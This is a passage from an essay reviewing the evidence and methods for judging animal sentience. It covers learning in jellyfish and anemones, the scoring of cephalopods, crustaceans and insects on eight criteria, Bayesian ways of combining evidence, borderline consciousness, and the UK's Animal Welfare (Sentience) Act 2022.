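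Andrews's proposal that scientists assume worms can feel might well encourage good research. But if worms feel nothing, scientists who make this assumption will describe unfelt nociception in great detail and call it pain. They would need some way to discover the mistake, and Andrews cannot use markers to provide one.

Crump and colleagues reply that scientists should remain open to the possibility that worms are sentient, but that assuming it would be closed-minded. They describe the rule about three criteria as a rule of thumb that anyone may depart from with a good reason. They think Irvine has given one, because the worm fails several of the other criteria. They also intend the behavioural criteria to pick out responses that depend on central processing of many kinds of information, so a behaviour counts for much less if a very simple mechanism turns out to produce it. This is a fair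 reply about the worm's trade-offs, which three neurons can be enough to produce. But it means behaviour alone is no longer the test, and Birch's group cannot yet say how complex the central processing has to be.

They have a weaker answer to the complaint that markers never exclude any animal. In reviews of cephalopods, decapods and insects, they found no case where the evidence leaned towards an animal failing a criterion. They suggest that journals may be reluctant to publish negative results, but also point out that we would expect the same pattern if the animals are sentient. *Can a marker approach exclude?* raises the further possibility that we could know when consciousness is present but never when it is absent. The worm is probably the best animal for testing whether a marker can count against sentience, because a connection missing from its wiring diagram is very likely to be missing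 from the worm itself.

The trilemma is also less restrictive than it looks. Someone who was almost certain that worms feel nothing could accept all four markers, become somewhat less sure, and still think it unlikely that worms feel anything. That person would have to drop the phrase "substantial evidence" for worms but could keep the markers.

### Learning without a central brain

Cnidarians such as jellyfish and sea anemones have no central brain. Until recently there was little reason to think they could learn to connect one event with another. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* found only one positive report, of an anemone that learned to contract when a light predicted a shock, and later researchers had failed to replicate the result.

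Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, also paired a light with a shock, using the starlet sea anemone, which pulls in its tentacles when shocked. According to ScienceAlert, they randomly assigned groups of 10 or 18 anemones to different treatments. Some received the light and the shock together, while in control groups the two did not coincide. After repeated training, 72 per cent of the anemones that had received them together pulled in their tentacles at the light alone. They found no such learning in any control group, so sensitisation alone cannot explain the result.

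The evidence from jellyfish goes a little further. The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) describes experiments by Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues on the Caribbean box jellyfish, a fingernail-sized animal that hunts among mangrove roots. Its skin is one cell thick, so collisions are dangerous. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* explains that when an obstacle appears, the jellyfish turns away by pulsing its bell faster and contracting it unevenly. Four small structures called rhopalia hang from the bell, each with six eyes and about a thousand neurons.

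A root looks darker against the water as the jellyfish gets closer, but how much darker depends on how murky the water is that day. Bielecki and colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank whose wall had white stripes and grey ones faint enough to resemble distant roots. At first the animals often bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they kept about 50 per cent further from it, hit it half as often and made four times as many successful turns.

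The researchers then showed moving grey bars to rhopalia they had removed from jellyfish. At first, the rhopalia did not respond to the faint bars. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electric pulses, which imitated a collision, the rhopalia began to produce the signals that make a jellyfish turn. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that five training sessions were enough, and that bars and pulses presented separately had no effect. This control again rules out a general increase in sensitivity.

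The anemones learned by classical conditioning to associate a signal with a shock that came at the same time. The rhopalia learned in much the same way. The intact jellyfish may have done something harder, since they learned from the results of their own swimming, and the commentary *Associative learning* (2023) treats this as the first convincing case of instrumental learning in a cnidarian. But the jellyfish already turned away from dark objects, and they learned to make the same turn at a paler one rather than learning a new action, which is close to what Mason and Lavery call an adjusted reflex. Neither experiment tested learning across a gap in time, reversal learning, or building one association on another, so there is no evidence that these animals have the unlimited associative learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka associate with consciousness.

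Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* quotes Bielecki's suggestion that learning may be "an integral part of nerve cells, or very limited circuitry". If that is right, simple associative learning is nearly as old as neurons and is a poor way to tell which animals feel. Learning in an isolated rhopalium, one of the jellyfish's clusters of eyes and nerves, is an even more extreme case than learning in a rat's isolated spinal cord.

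Jellyfish currently fail Crump and colleagues' criterion for brain regions because they have no brain, whatever their nerve nets can do, but it does not follow that they feel nothing. *Setting the Pace* describes the four rhopalia as integrative centres, one in each quarter of the body, connected by a ring nerve and nerve nets. The biologist Mark Briffa argues that a decentralised net might perform the integration that sentience requires. Crump and colleagues find this idea intriguing and would consider changing their criterion if animals with such nets also showed the behavioural markers.

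### Bivalves and comb jellies

Clams, mussels, oysters and scallops are bivalves, which have separate ganglia and no central brain. An adult oyster stays cemented in one place and closes its shell when something disturbs it. Some people argue that pain would be useless to an animal that cannot move away from harm. This argument has some force for oysters, although even an oyster has to choose when to open. It does not apply to scallops, which have dozens of eyes and swim away from starfish by clapping their shells together. The case for sentience in bivalves is weak mainly because researchers have done few experiments that bear on the behavioural criteria.

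Comb jellies look like jellyfish but belong to a different group, and swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reconstructed part of the nervous system of a young comb jelly from electron microscope images. In the nerve net under its skin, the membranes of neighbouring neurons were joined, whereas most animals' neurons meet at junctions with a gap between the cells. Other neurons in the comb jelly had ordinary junctions. The fusion makes it hard to count the neurons in the net or draw a standard wiring diagram. Comb jellies may also have been the first group to branch off from other animals, so some biologists suspect that their neurons evolved separately. We are therefore unlikely to learn whether comb jellies have experiences by comparing their nervous systems with other animals' brains.

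### Which evidence for bees and crabs survives

Someone who is confident that worms feel nothing should not be much impressed by nociceptors, painkiller effects or simple conditioning in a crab, because worms show them too. That person would have to set aside much of the evidence for sentience in crustaceans. For example, almost all of what the nerve recordings from shore crabs and the effects of lidocaine on Norway lobsters show has a counterpart in worms.

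The comparison with the worm does not undermine other findings. Bumblebees used learned colours and locations to choose between hot and cool feeders, whereas chemicals attract or repel the worm directly. Hermit crabs examine a new shell by sight, then feel its outside and inside with their legs and claws, and they remember what they find for up to 40 minutes. Irvine considers this far more convincing than the mere fact that crabs trade off avoiding a shock against keeping a shell. She also notes that crabs that left their shells and went far away tended to be heavier, perhaps because a heavy crab can more easily take a shell from another. If so, the crabs were taking their own size into account as well as the shock and the smell of predators.

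Irvine also reports a problem with the best-known trade-off. In 2016 Magee and Elwood suggested that the position of the wires might have made the shocks stronger in the less preferred shells. Stronger shocks would then explain why the crabs left those shells sooner. Their suggestion does not fit well with the finding that crabs in both kinds of shell first flinched at about the same voltage, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with the current measured inside each shell.

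The more sophisticated abilities, which worms seem to lack, often have nothing to do with pain. A crab that compares shells well shows that it can combine and remember information. This is evidence of consciousness only if consciousness has something to do with such abilities, and it is even weaker evidence of pain. Simple responses to harm are more clearly related to pain, but worms have them too. The bumblebees' choice between heat and sugar is valuable because it involves both a response to harm and a more complex ability.

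The difference between goldfish and worms may also be smaller than Irvine thinks. Some evidence suggests that worms can learn about places, which would give them part of what Irvine thinks sets goldfish apart. After an electric shock, worms also speed up and ignore food for a time, and the researchers who found this compared the state to fear. Thirty years ago, many biologists assumed that *C. elegans* was too simple to learn anything.

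Even if worms make trade-offs without feeling, it would be a mistake to infer that crabs do too. The two animals may reach similar decisions by different means, as a person and a thermostat can both respond to a cold room.

### Cases with no definite answer

All this assumes that the worm either feels something or does not, and that the difficulty is finding out which. Some philosophers think that certain animals may instead be borderline cases of consciousness, meaning that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they have experiences, just as some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald.

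Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues that borderline cases of consciousness probably exist. Nervous systems differ by small steps, both between species and as an embryo grows. Unless almost everything is conscious, or only humans are, consciousness must either appear suddenly at one of these steps or pass through a stage where it is neither definitely present nor definitely absent. He thinks a sudden appearance is unlikely because no single small change seems important enough to make the difference.

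Many people nevertheless feel that experience must be either present or absent. Powell and Mikhalevich (2020) compare sentience to pregnancy, because an animal's experiences can vary in kind and amount, but it must either have some or have none. They quote Tim Bayne and colleagues, who wrote that "to be conscious of more is not to be more conscious". When we try to imagine something halfway between feeling and not feeling, we imagine a very dim sensation, which is still definitely a sensation. Schwitzgebel replies that this would happen even if borderline cases were common, since anything we can imagine from the inside will seem like an experience. His reply weakens the intuition but does not show that it is false. The comparison with pregnancy gives the intuition little support, because fertilisation and implantation take days and a pregnancy has no exact starting moment.

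Veit and Huebner (2020), in *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience*, object on other grounds to the search for a line between sentient animals and the rest. They start with a 1646 letter in which Descartes considered whether no animals, some animals or all animals are sentient. He rejected "all" because it would include oysters and sponges, and "some" because any threshold of complexity would be arbitrary. That left the view that only humans are sentient, which hardly anyone now accepts. Veit and Huebner suggest reconsidering "all". They see no single trait that all sentient animals have and others lack, and think that researchers should study the many kinds of sentience instead of looking for a boundary. Veit (2022), in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, takes the growing lists of criteria as a sign that sentience has many dimensions, and Veit (2026), in *Where Does Sentience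 Begin?*, again argues against a sharp line.

Feelings probably do vary in more than one way, but an ability can have many dimensions and still be completely absent. Musical talent, for example, includes rhythm, pitch and memory, and an oyster has none of them. If every animal has at least minimal sentience, then a worm definitely feels something and is not a borderline case. The line between sentient and non-sentient life would then fall somewhere around the origin of animals, and placing it there would need as much explanation as placing it anywhere else.

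Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, defends a much stronger kind of indeterminacy. He accepts global workspace theory and thinks consciousness in people is simply the sharing of information across the brain, with no extra property behind it. People get their concept of experience by attending to their own. To apply it to another species, they have to ask whether that animal's brain is similar enough to theirs, and Carruthers argues that nothing in the concept determines how similar is enough. An animal's brain may share information widely but lack things that accompany this in people, such as language and self-reflection. In his view, once we have described these similarities and differences, there is no further fact about whether the animal is conscious.

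His conclusion depends on that theory and on his view of where the concept comes from, so someone who rejects either has no reason to accept it. It would also apply to far more than worms. Many people will find it hard to believe that there is no fact about whether a dog has experiences, and may therefore doubt the premises.

Someone who gives a worm a 5 per cent chance of feeling pain assumes that the question has an answer. If the worm is a borderline case, that assumption is wrong, and even complete knowledge of its 302 neurons would not move the figure to 0 or 100. Schwitzgebel's argument allows worms and jellyfish to be borderline cases while bees and crabs are clearly sentient or clearly not. On Carruthers's view, the question would have no answer for bees and crabs either.

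## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Anyone who thinks there is an answer to whether crabs and bees are sentient still has to reach a judgement from mixed findings. The evidence for nociceptors is solid but has little to do with feeling. Evidence that animals value pain relief would be more informative, but it comes from very few experiments. Researchers have tried counting how many criteria an animal meets and calculating a probability of sentience.

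### From experiments to a score

Birch and colleagues count how many of eight criteria a group of animals meets, but first they state how confident they are that it meets each one. Schnell and colleagues, who are the same five researchers, define the confidence levels in a later review of cephalopods. Very high confidence means that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. High confidence means that good evidence clearly outweighs any evidence on the other side. Medium confidence means that the reviewers have doubts about the quality or amount of evidence. Low confidence means that there is too little good evidence to judge, not that the animal probably fails the criterion.

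Only criteria met with high or very high confidence count towards the score. A score of three means "substantial" evidence of sentience, five means "strong" evidence and seven means "very strong" evidence. Birch and his colleagues propose that a score of five is enough for lawmakers to treat a group of animals as sentient, as a precaution.

The cephalopod scores below come from the final version of the review, which Schnell and colleagues published in 2026. Those for crustaceans come from the 2021 report, and *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022) gives the same figures for crabs, clawed lobsters and crayfish. The insect scores come from Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain? A review of the neural and behavioural evidence*, and from a summary by Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*

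| Animals | Criteria met, out of 8 | Changes and newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 6 | 7 in 2021 |
| Cuttlefish | 6 | 4 in 2021 |
| Squid | 5 | 4 in 2021 |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Same as in 2021 |
| True crabs | 5 | Recordings of harm signals in shore crabs (2024) may strengthen criterion 3 |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | – |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | The painkiller study on Norway lobsters (2026) concerns a criterion they already met |
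| Spiny lobsters | 2 | – |
| Caridean shrimps, such as glass prawns | 2 | – |
| Penaeid shrimps, which include most farmed species | 1 | – |
| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 | – |
| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 | – |
| Adult bees, wasps and ants | 4 | Grooming by bumblebees (2024) could make it 5 |
| Adult crickets, grasshoppers, butterflies and moths | 3–4 | Grooming by crickets (2026) could add a point for crickets and grasshoppers |
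| Adult beetles | Fewer than 3 | – |

The scores have changed since 2021 because of new experiments and a reassessment of earlier evidence. Octopuses lost a point because reviewers came to doubt the evidence that octopuses value pain relief, since it lacked a control group. Cuttlefish gained two points, largely from the experiment in which lidocaine stopped them grooming an injected arm. Squid gained one point after a study of painkillers in bobtail squid. Bees would reach the threshold for precaution if reviewers found the experiment on bees' grooming convincing enough, which depends on whether they regard the grooming as flexible or as a reflex.

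### Why low scores are hard to read

A nautilus scores one because hardly anyone has studied it. Low scores have so far reflected a lack of research rather than failed tests. Birch and colleagues say the 2021 report found no clear failures partly because they chose animals that already seemed plausible candidates for sentience, namely cephalopods and decapods. They think a review of jellyfish might well have found some.

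A competing list of 17 signs of pain gives a similar result. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (2021) reports that researchers had tested decapods for 14 of the signs and found all 14.

One experiment tested whether injured honeybees would seek pain relief, and found that they drank no more of a morphine solution than uninjured bees. This is very weak evidence against pain in bees, because insects have no opioid receptors for morphine to act on. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues also point out that the bees had the morphine feeder and an ordinary feeder side by side, so even an animal that morphine could help might not have worked out which feeder had helped it.

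### Objections to counting

The evidence doesn't favour a cut-off of five criteria over four or six. The 2026 review calls the evidence for squid "substantial", although five criteria would have counted as strong evidence in 2021. Crump and colleagues treat the grades as a rule of thumb, which excuses an imprecise cut-off but gives no reason to put it at five.

Defenders of the threshold point out that when the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds in 1970, the published research would have given birds a score of about three, mostly from work on pigeons. If that decision was right, they argue, it seems inconsistent to demand more than five from insects. This is a good argument against requiring near-certainty before taking any precautions. It is less persuasive as support for the specific threshold, because people in 1970 could reasonably have thought birds more likely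 than flies to be sentient before looking at any experiments.

Several commentators object that the criteria overlap. An animal that meets criterion 3 must also meet criteria 1 and 2, because a pathway from nociceptors to an integrative brain region requires both. One anatomical discovery can therefore satisfy three criteria, which is enough for "substantial" evidence. One experiment can also support two criteria, as the lidocaine experiment on cuttlefish did for the painkiller and self-protection criteria.

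Crump and colleagues accept that the criteria are not fully independent. They prefer a long and varied list because researchers disagree about which signs are best, and because a neglected species is more likely to have been studied for at least a few signs on a longer list. These are good reasons for using eight criteria, but they do not justify adding up the criteria as if each were a separate piece of evidence.

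Other commentators would give some criteria more weight. Crump and colleagues reply that nobody agrees on the weights. For example, Jablonka and Ginsburg would emphasise learning, while Key and Brown would emphasise nervous system organisation. But giving every criterion one point also assigns weights, and equal weights are an odd choice because Crump and colleagues themselves regard nociceptors as weaker evidence than the criteria meant to distinguish pain from nociception.

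The choice of criteria affects how the animals compare. If one counts only the four behavioural criteria, octopuses, cuttlefish, true crabs, adult flies and adult cockroaches each score two. Squid and hermit crabs score one. Clawed lobsters and crayfish score zero, so their "substantial" evidence comes entirely from studies of their nervous systems and their responses to drugs.

Well-studied animals also score higher. Flies and cockroaches score above bees partly because both groups include popular laboratory species. This is reasonable for a measure of how much evidence exists, but it makes the score a poor way to rank animals, so a fly's six and a bee's four do not mean that a fly is more likely to feel pain.

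The reviewers also apply results from a few species to a whole order. Much of the evidence for the order that contains bees, wasps and ants comes from bumblebees and honeybees, yet most species in that order are tiny parasitic wasps. The bees' score therefore also applies to the wasps that leave a patch of hosts by a fixed rule. Birch and colleagues answer that laws protecting all vertebrates already rely on generalising from laboratory rats and a few other species. Whether that is reasonable depends on the trait. Genes for detecting harm are ancient and widespread in insects, so an unstudied flea very probably has them, but it is much less safe to assume that a flea can learn what a honeybee can.

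### The same evidence as a probability

Marian Dawkins, a biologist who studies animal welfare, makes a more basic objection. Each criterion is an uncertain sign of sentience, so an animal could meet all eight beyond doubt and still feel nothing. Crump and colleagues agree that this is possible, but argue that it becomes less likely as the lines of evidence multiply, because an animal without feelings would have had to evolve an unfelt way of meeting each criterion. How quickly the likelihood falls depends on how independent the lines of evidence are.

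We can combine the evidence precisely with Bayes' rule, starting with the odds that the animal is sentient and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone gives crabs a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, or odds of 1 to 9, before looking at any markers. Crabs turn out to have five markers, each twice as probable in sentient animals as in others. If the markers are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The odds become 32 to 9, a probability of 78 per cent.

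Now suppose that the markers overlap heavily, so that once the first is known, each of the other four has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The combined ratio is 2 × 1.1⁴, or about 2.9, and the probability rises only to 25 per cent.

| Probability before the evidence | After five independent markers | After five overlapping markers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 10% | 78% | 25% |
| 50% | 97% | 75% |

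A crab with these five markers scores five in every cell of the table, but the probability ranges from 3 to 97 per cent. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) cite Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Five markers that all depend on the same few circuits for handling harm would provide little independent evidence, like five copies of one newspaper or, at best, five newspapers that used the same news agency.

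Probabilities also distinguish a failed test from one that nobody has done, whereas both add nothing to the score. Suppose that 80 per cent of sentient animals and 40 per cent of non-sentient animals meet each criterion. Meeting one then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and failing one has a ratio of one third (20 per cent against 60). Take two animals that each meet three criteria, again starting at 10 per cent and treating the criteria as independent. If nobody has tested the first animal on the other five, its probability of sentience is 47 per cent. If the second has failed the other five, its probability is about 0.4 per cent. Irvine is therefore right that it matters which criteria the nematode fails, not just how many it meets.

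The likelihood ratios in all such calculations are hard to find because nobody can measure them on animals already known to feel or not to feel. Crump and colleagues draw on studies of people instead. They have found no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward, or tend a wound flexibly, and they infer that animals which do these things are unlike people acting unconsciously. But researchers have hardly been able to test whether people can, because they cannot reliably apply a noxious stimulus that people don't consciously feel. Until they can, the ratio for a marker such as a motivational trade-off is little more than an informed guess.

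### A chicken at 47 per cent

Shiller and colleagues get their likelihood ratios from theories. They built the Digital Consciousness Model mainly to assess AI systems, but also tried it on humans and chickens. The model includes 13 views of consciousness, such as global workspace theory and higher-order theory. For each view, Shiller and colleagues specify which features of a mind count as evidence of consciousness and how strongly. The model also includes 206 indicators, which are traits a system may have, and experts estimate how likely an animal is to have each one. The model then calculates the probability of consciousness under each view and averages the results.

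Every candidate started with a one-in-six probability of being conscious. For chickens, the final probability was 47 per cent when all 13 views had equal weight. That is surprisingly low, since many scientists are fairly confident that birds are conscious. Under individual views, the probability ranged from 20 per cent for higher-order theory to 82 per cent for a view that links consciousness to controlling a body in pursuit of goals. In terms of likelihood ratios, the same facts about chickens multiply the odds of consciousness by only 1.25 under the first view and by about 23 under the second.

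The answer therefore depends largely on the weights given to the views. Someone who considered only those two views would arrive at 51 per cent if they found them equally plausible, and about 70 per cent if they found the bodily view four times as plausible as the other. Shiller and colleagues also tried weights based on how plausible 13 experts found each view. The result was 49 per cent, close to the result with equal weights, because the experts disagreed so much.

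They warn against concluding that chickens have about a 50 per cent chance of being conscious, mainly because the figure depends so much on the starting probability. If their overall likelihood ratio for chickens stays at 4.6, a starting probability of 50 per cent gives 82 per cent instead. Only two experts supplied the data on chickens, and the model ignores much of the overlap between indicators. Even humans reach only 85 per cent, because the model leaves out people's knowledge of their own consciousness.

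Shiller and colleagues hope to apply the model to insects and nematodes. The chicken result suggests that any figures they produce should be read against those for other animals. An estimate of 30 per cent for a bee would mean something quite different if the estimate for a chicken were 47 per cent than if it were 95. Comparisons between animals are also more robust than the figures themselves, because changing the shared starting point did not change the ranking of the systems they tested. Like most theories of consciousness, the model leaves open whether any of an animal's experiences feel bad.

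### Where to start

Much of the argument about insects is about what to assume before studying them, because the starting probability has such a large effect on the conclusion. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, describes the traditional assumption that animals lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise. He attributes this assumption in science partly to a preference for missing a real effect over reporting a false one. In policy, he thinks it may also come partly from the wish to keep using animals in ways that would be hard to justify if they were conscious.

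Andrews would reverse the assumption and presume that all animals are conscious. The philosopher Mike Dacey rejects defaults, and so does Sober, who argues that both mistakes are bad and that scientists should not favour either in advance. Neutrality is the most attractive of these positions for someone trying to find out what is true, but it does not determine a starting probability. One person might start at 50 per cent because there are two possibilities. Shiller and colleagues chose one sixth, partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see.

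A default assumption is most harmful when no evidence can change it. Someone who starts with a zero probability that crabs are sentient will stay at zero whatever crabs do, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Evidence also can't change the mind of someone who starts out certain that they are sentient. A sceptic and a believer with less extreme views will move closer together as independent evidence accumulates, provided they agree on the likelihood ratios, but they may stay far apart for a long time if the evidence overlaps heavily.

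Sebo suggests that people can use different assumptions for different purposes. When scientists report what the evidence supports, they may need to be cautious about attributing consciousness. When they choose what to study, they may learn more by assuming that an animal has experiences and letting that guide what they test. He acknowledges the risk that the public will mistake the working assumption for a finding. That risk seems serious for insects, because headline writers already tend to change "may feel pain" to "feel pain".

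### The cost of each mistake

Deciding how to treat an animal requires judging both how likely it is to be sentient and how bad each possible mistake would be. If people wrongly treat crabs as sentient, they spend money and effort on animals that cannot benefit, and may neglect animals that can. If they wrongly treat crabs as unfeeling, they may cause pain on an enormous scale.

Suppose that leaving a sentient animal unprotected is ten times as bad as protecting one that feels nothing. Protection is then worthwhile if the probability of sentience is above about 9 per cent. In the earlier table, a person who started at 10 per cent and thought the markers overlapped ended at 25 per cent, and so should support protection even while believing that crabs probably feel nothing. A person who started at 1 per cent ended at 3 per cent, and so should not support it. If the two mistakes were equally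 bad, protection would be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 50 per cent.

Scepticism about sentience is compatible with precaution. Adamo, who argues that insects probably feel no pain, reports taking precautions with the insects in her own laboratory. A minor change, such as using fewer insects in an experiment, needs a much lower probability of sentience to justify it than closing an industry does.

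One of Sebo's proposals is to multiply the probability of consciousness by the welfare at stake. This gives weight to large numbers of animals, but there are so many nematodes that even a tiny probability, multiplied by all of them, could outweigh almost anything else. Birch avoids this awkward consequence by asking for precautions only where there is a realistic chance that the animals are sentient, and then asking which precautions are proportionate. His approach is easier to accept, but people have to decide what counts as realistic, and they will disagree about worms for the same reasons that they disagree about the starting probability.

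### Scientists' statements and UK law

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) uses this standard. It states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects are conscious, and that it is "irresponsible" to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect them. Someone who gives insects a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being conscious could sign it. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reports that nearly 600 academics have done so. This shows that many academics take the possibility seriously, but it adds little to the evidence, since they are mostly judging the same published experiments.

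British lawmakers relied more directly on the scoring. The 2021 report recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers both groups. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2025) acknowledges that the evidence behind the Act is incomplete and that researchers still disagree about how to interpret it.

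Birch and colleagues argued against limiting the law to octopuses and true crabs, the animals that scored five or more, because that would favour the species scientists happen to have studied most. The Act therefore covers nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, which each scored one. It does not cover flies or cockroaches, which scored six in a review published later the same year. This difference is mainly due to timing and which animals the government asked about, so the Act's boundary is a poor guide to where the evidence is strongest.

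The Act allows ministers to add animals to its list, but there is no standing procedure for deciding when new evidence should lead them to consider it. On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals, including Veit and Crump, published an open letter asking the government for a clear and transparent procedure. They mentioned insects farmed for food and animal feed in particular. They also asked for consistent protection of the animals already on the list, since the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still does not cover octopuses or crabs.

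The letter does not propose a score that would trigger a review. Adult flies would already meet a threshold of five, but their larvae, which are what insect farms mostly kill, met only three or four criteria in the 2022 review. Officials would have to decide whether the larvae scored lower because they lack some of the traits being assessed or because fewer people have tested them.
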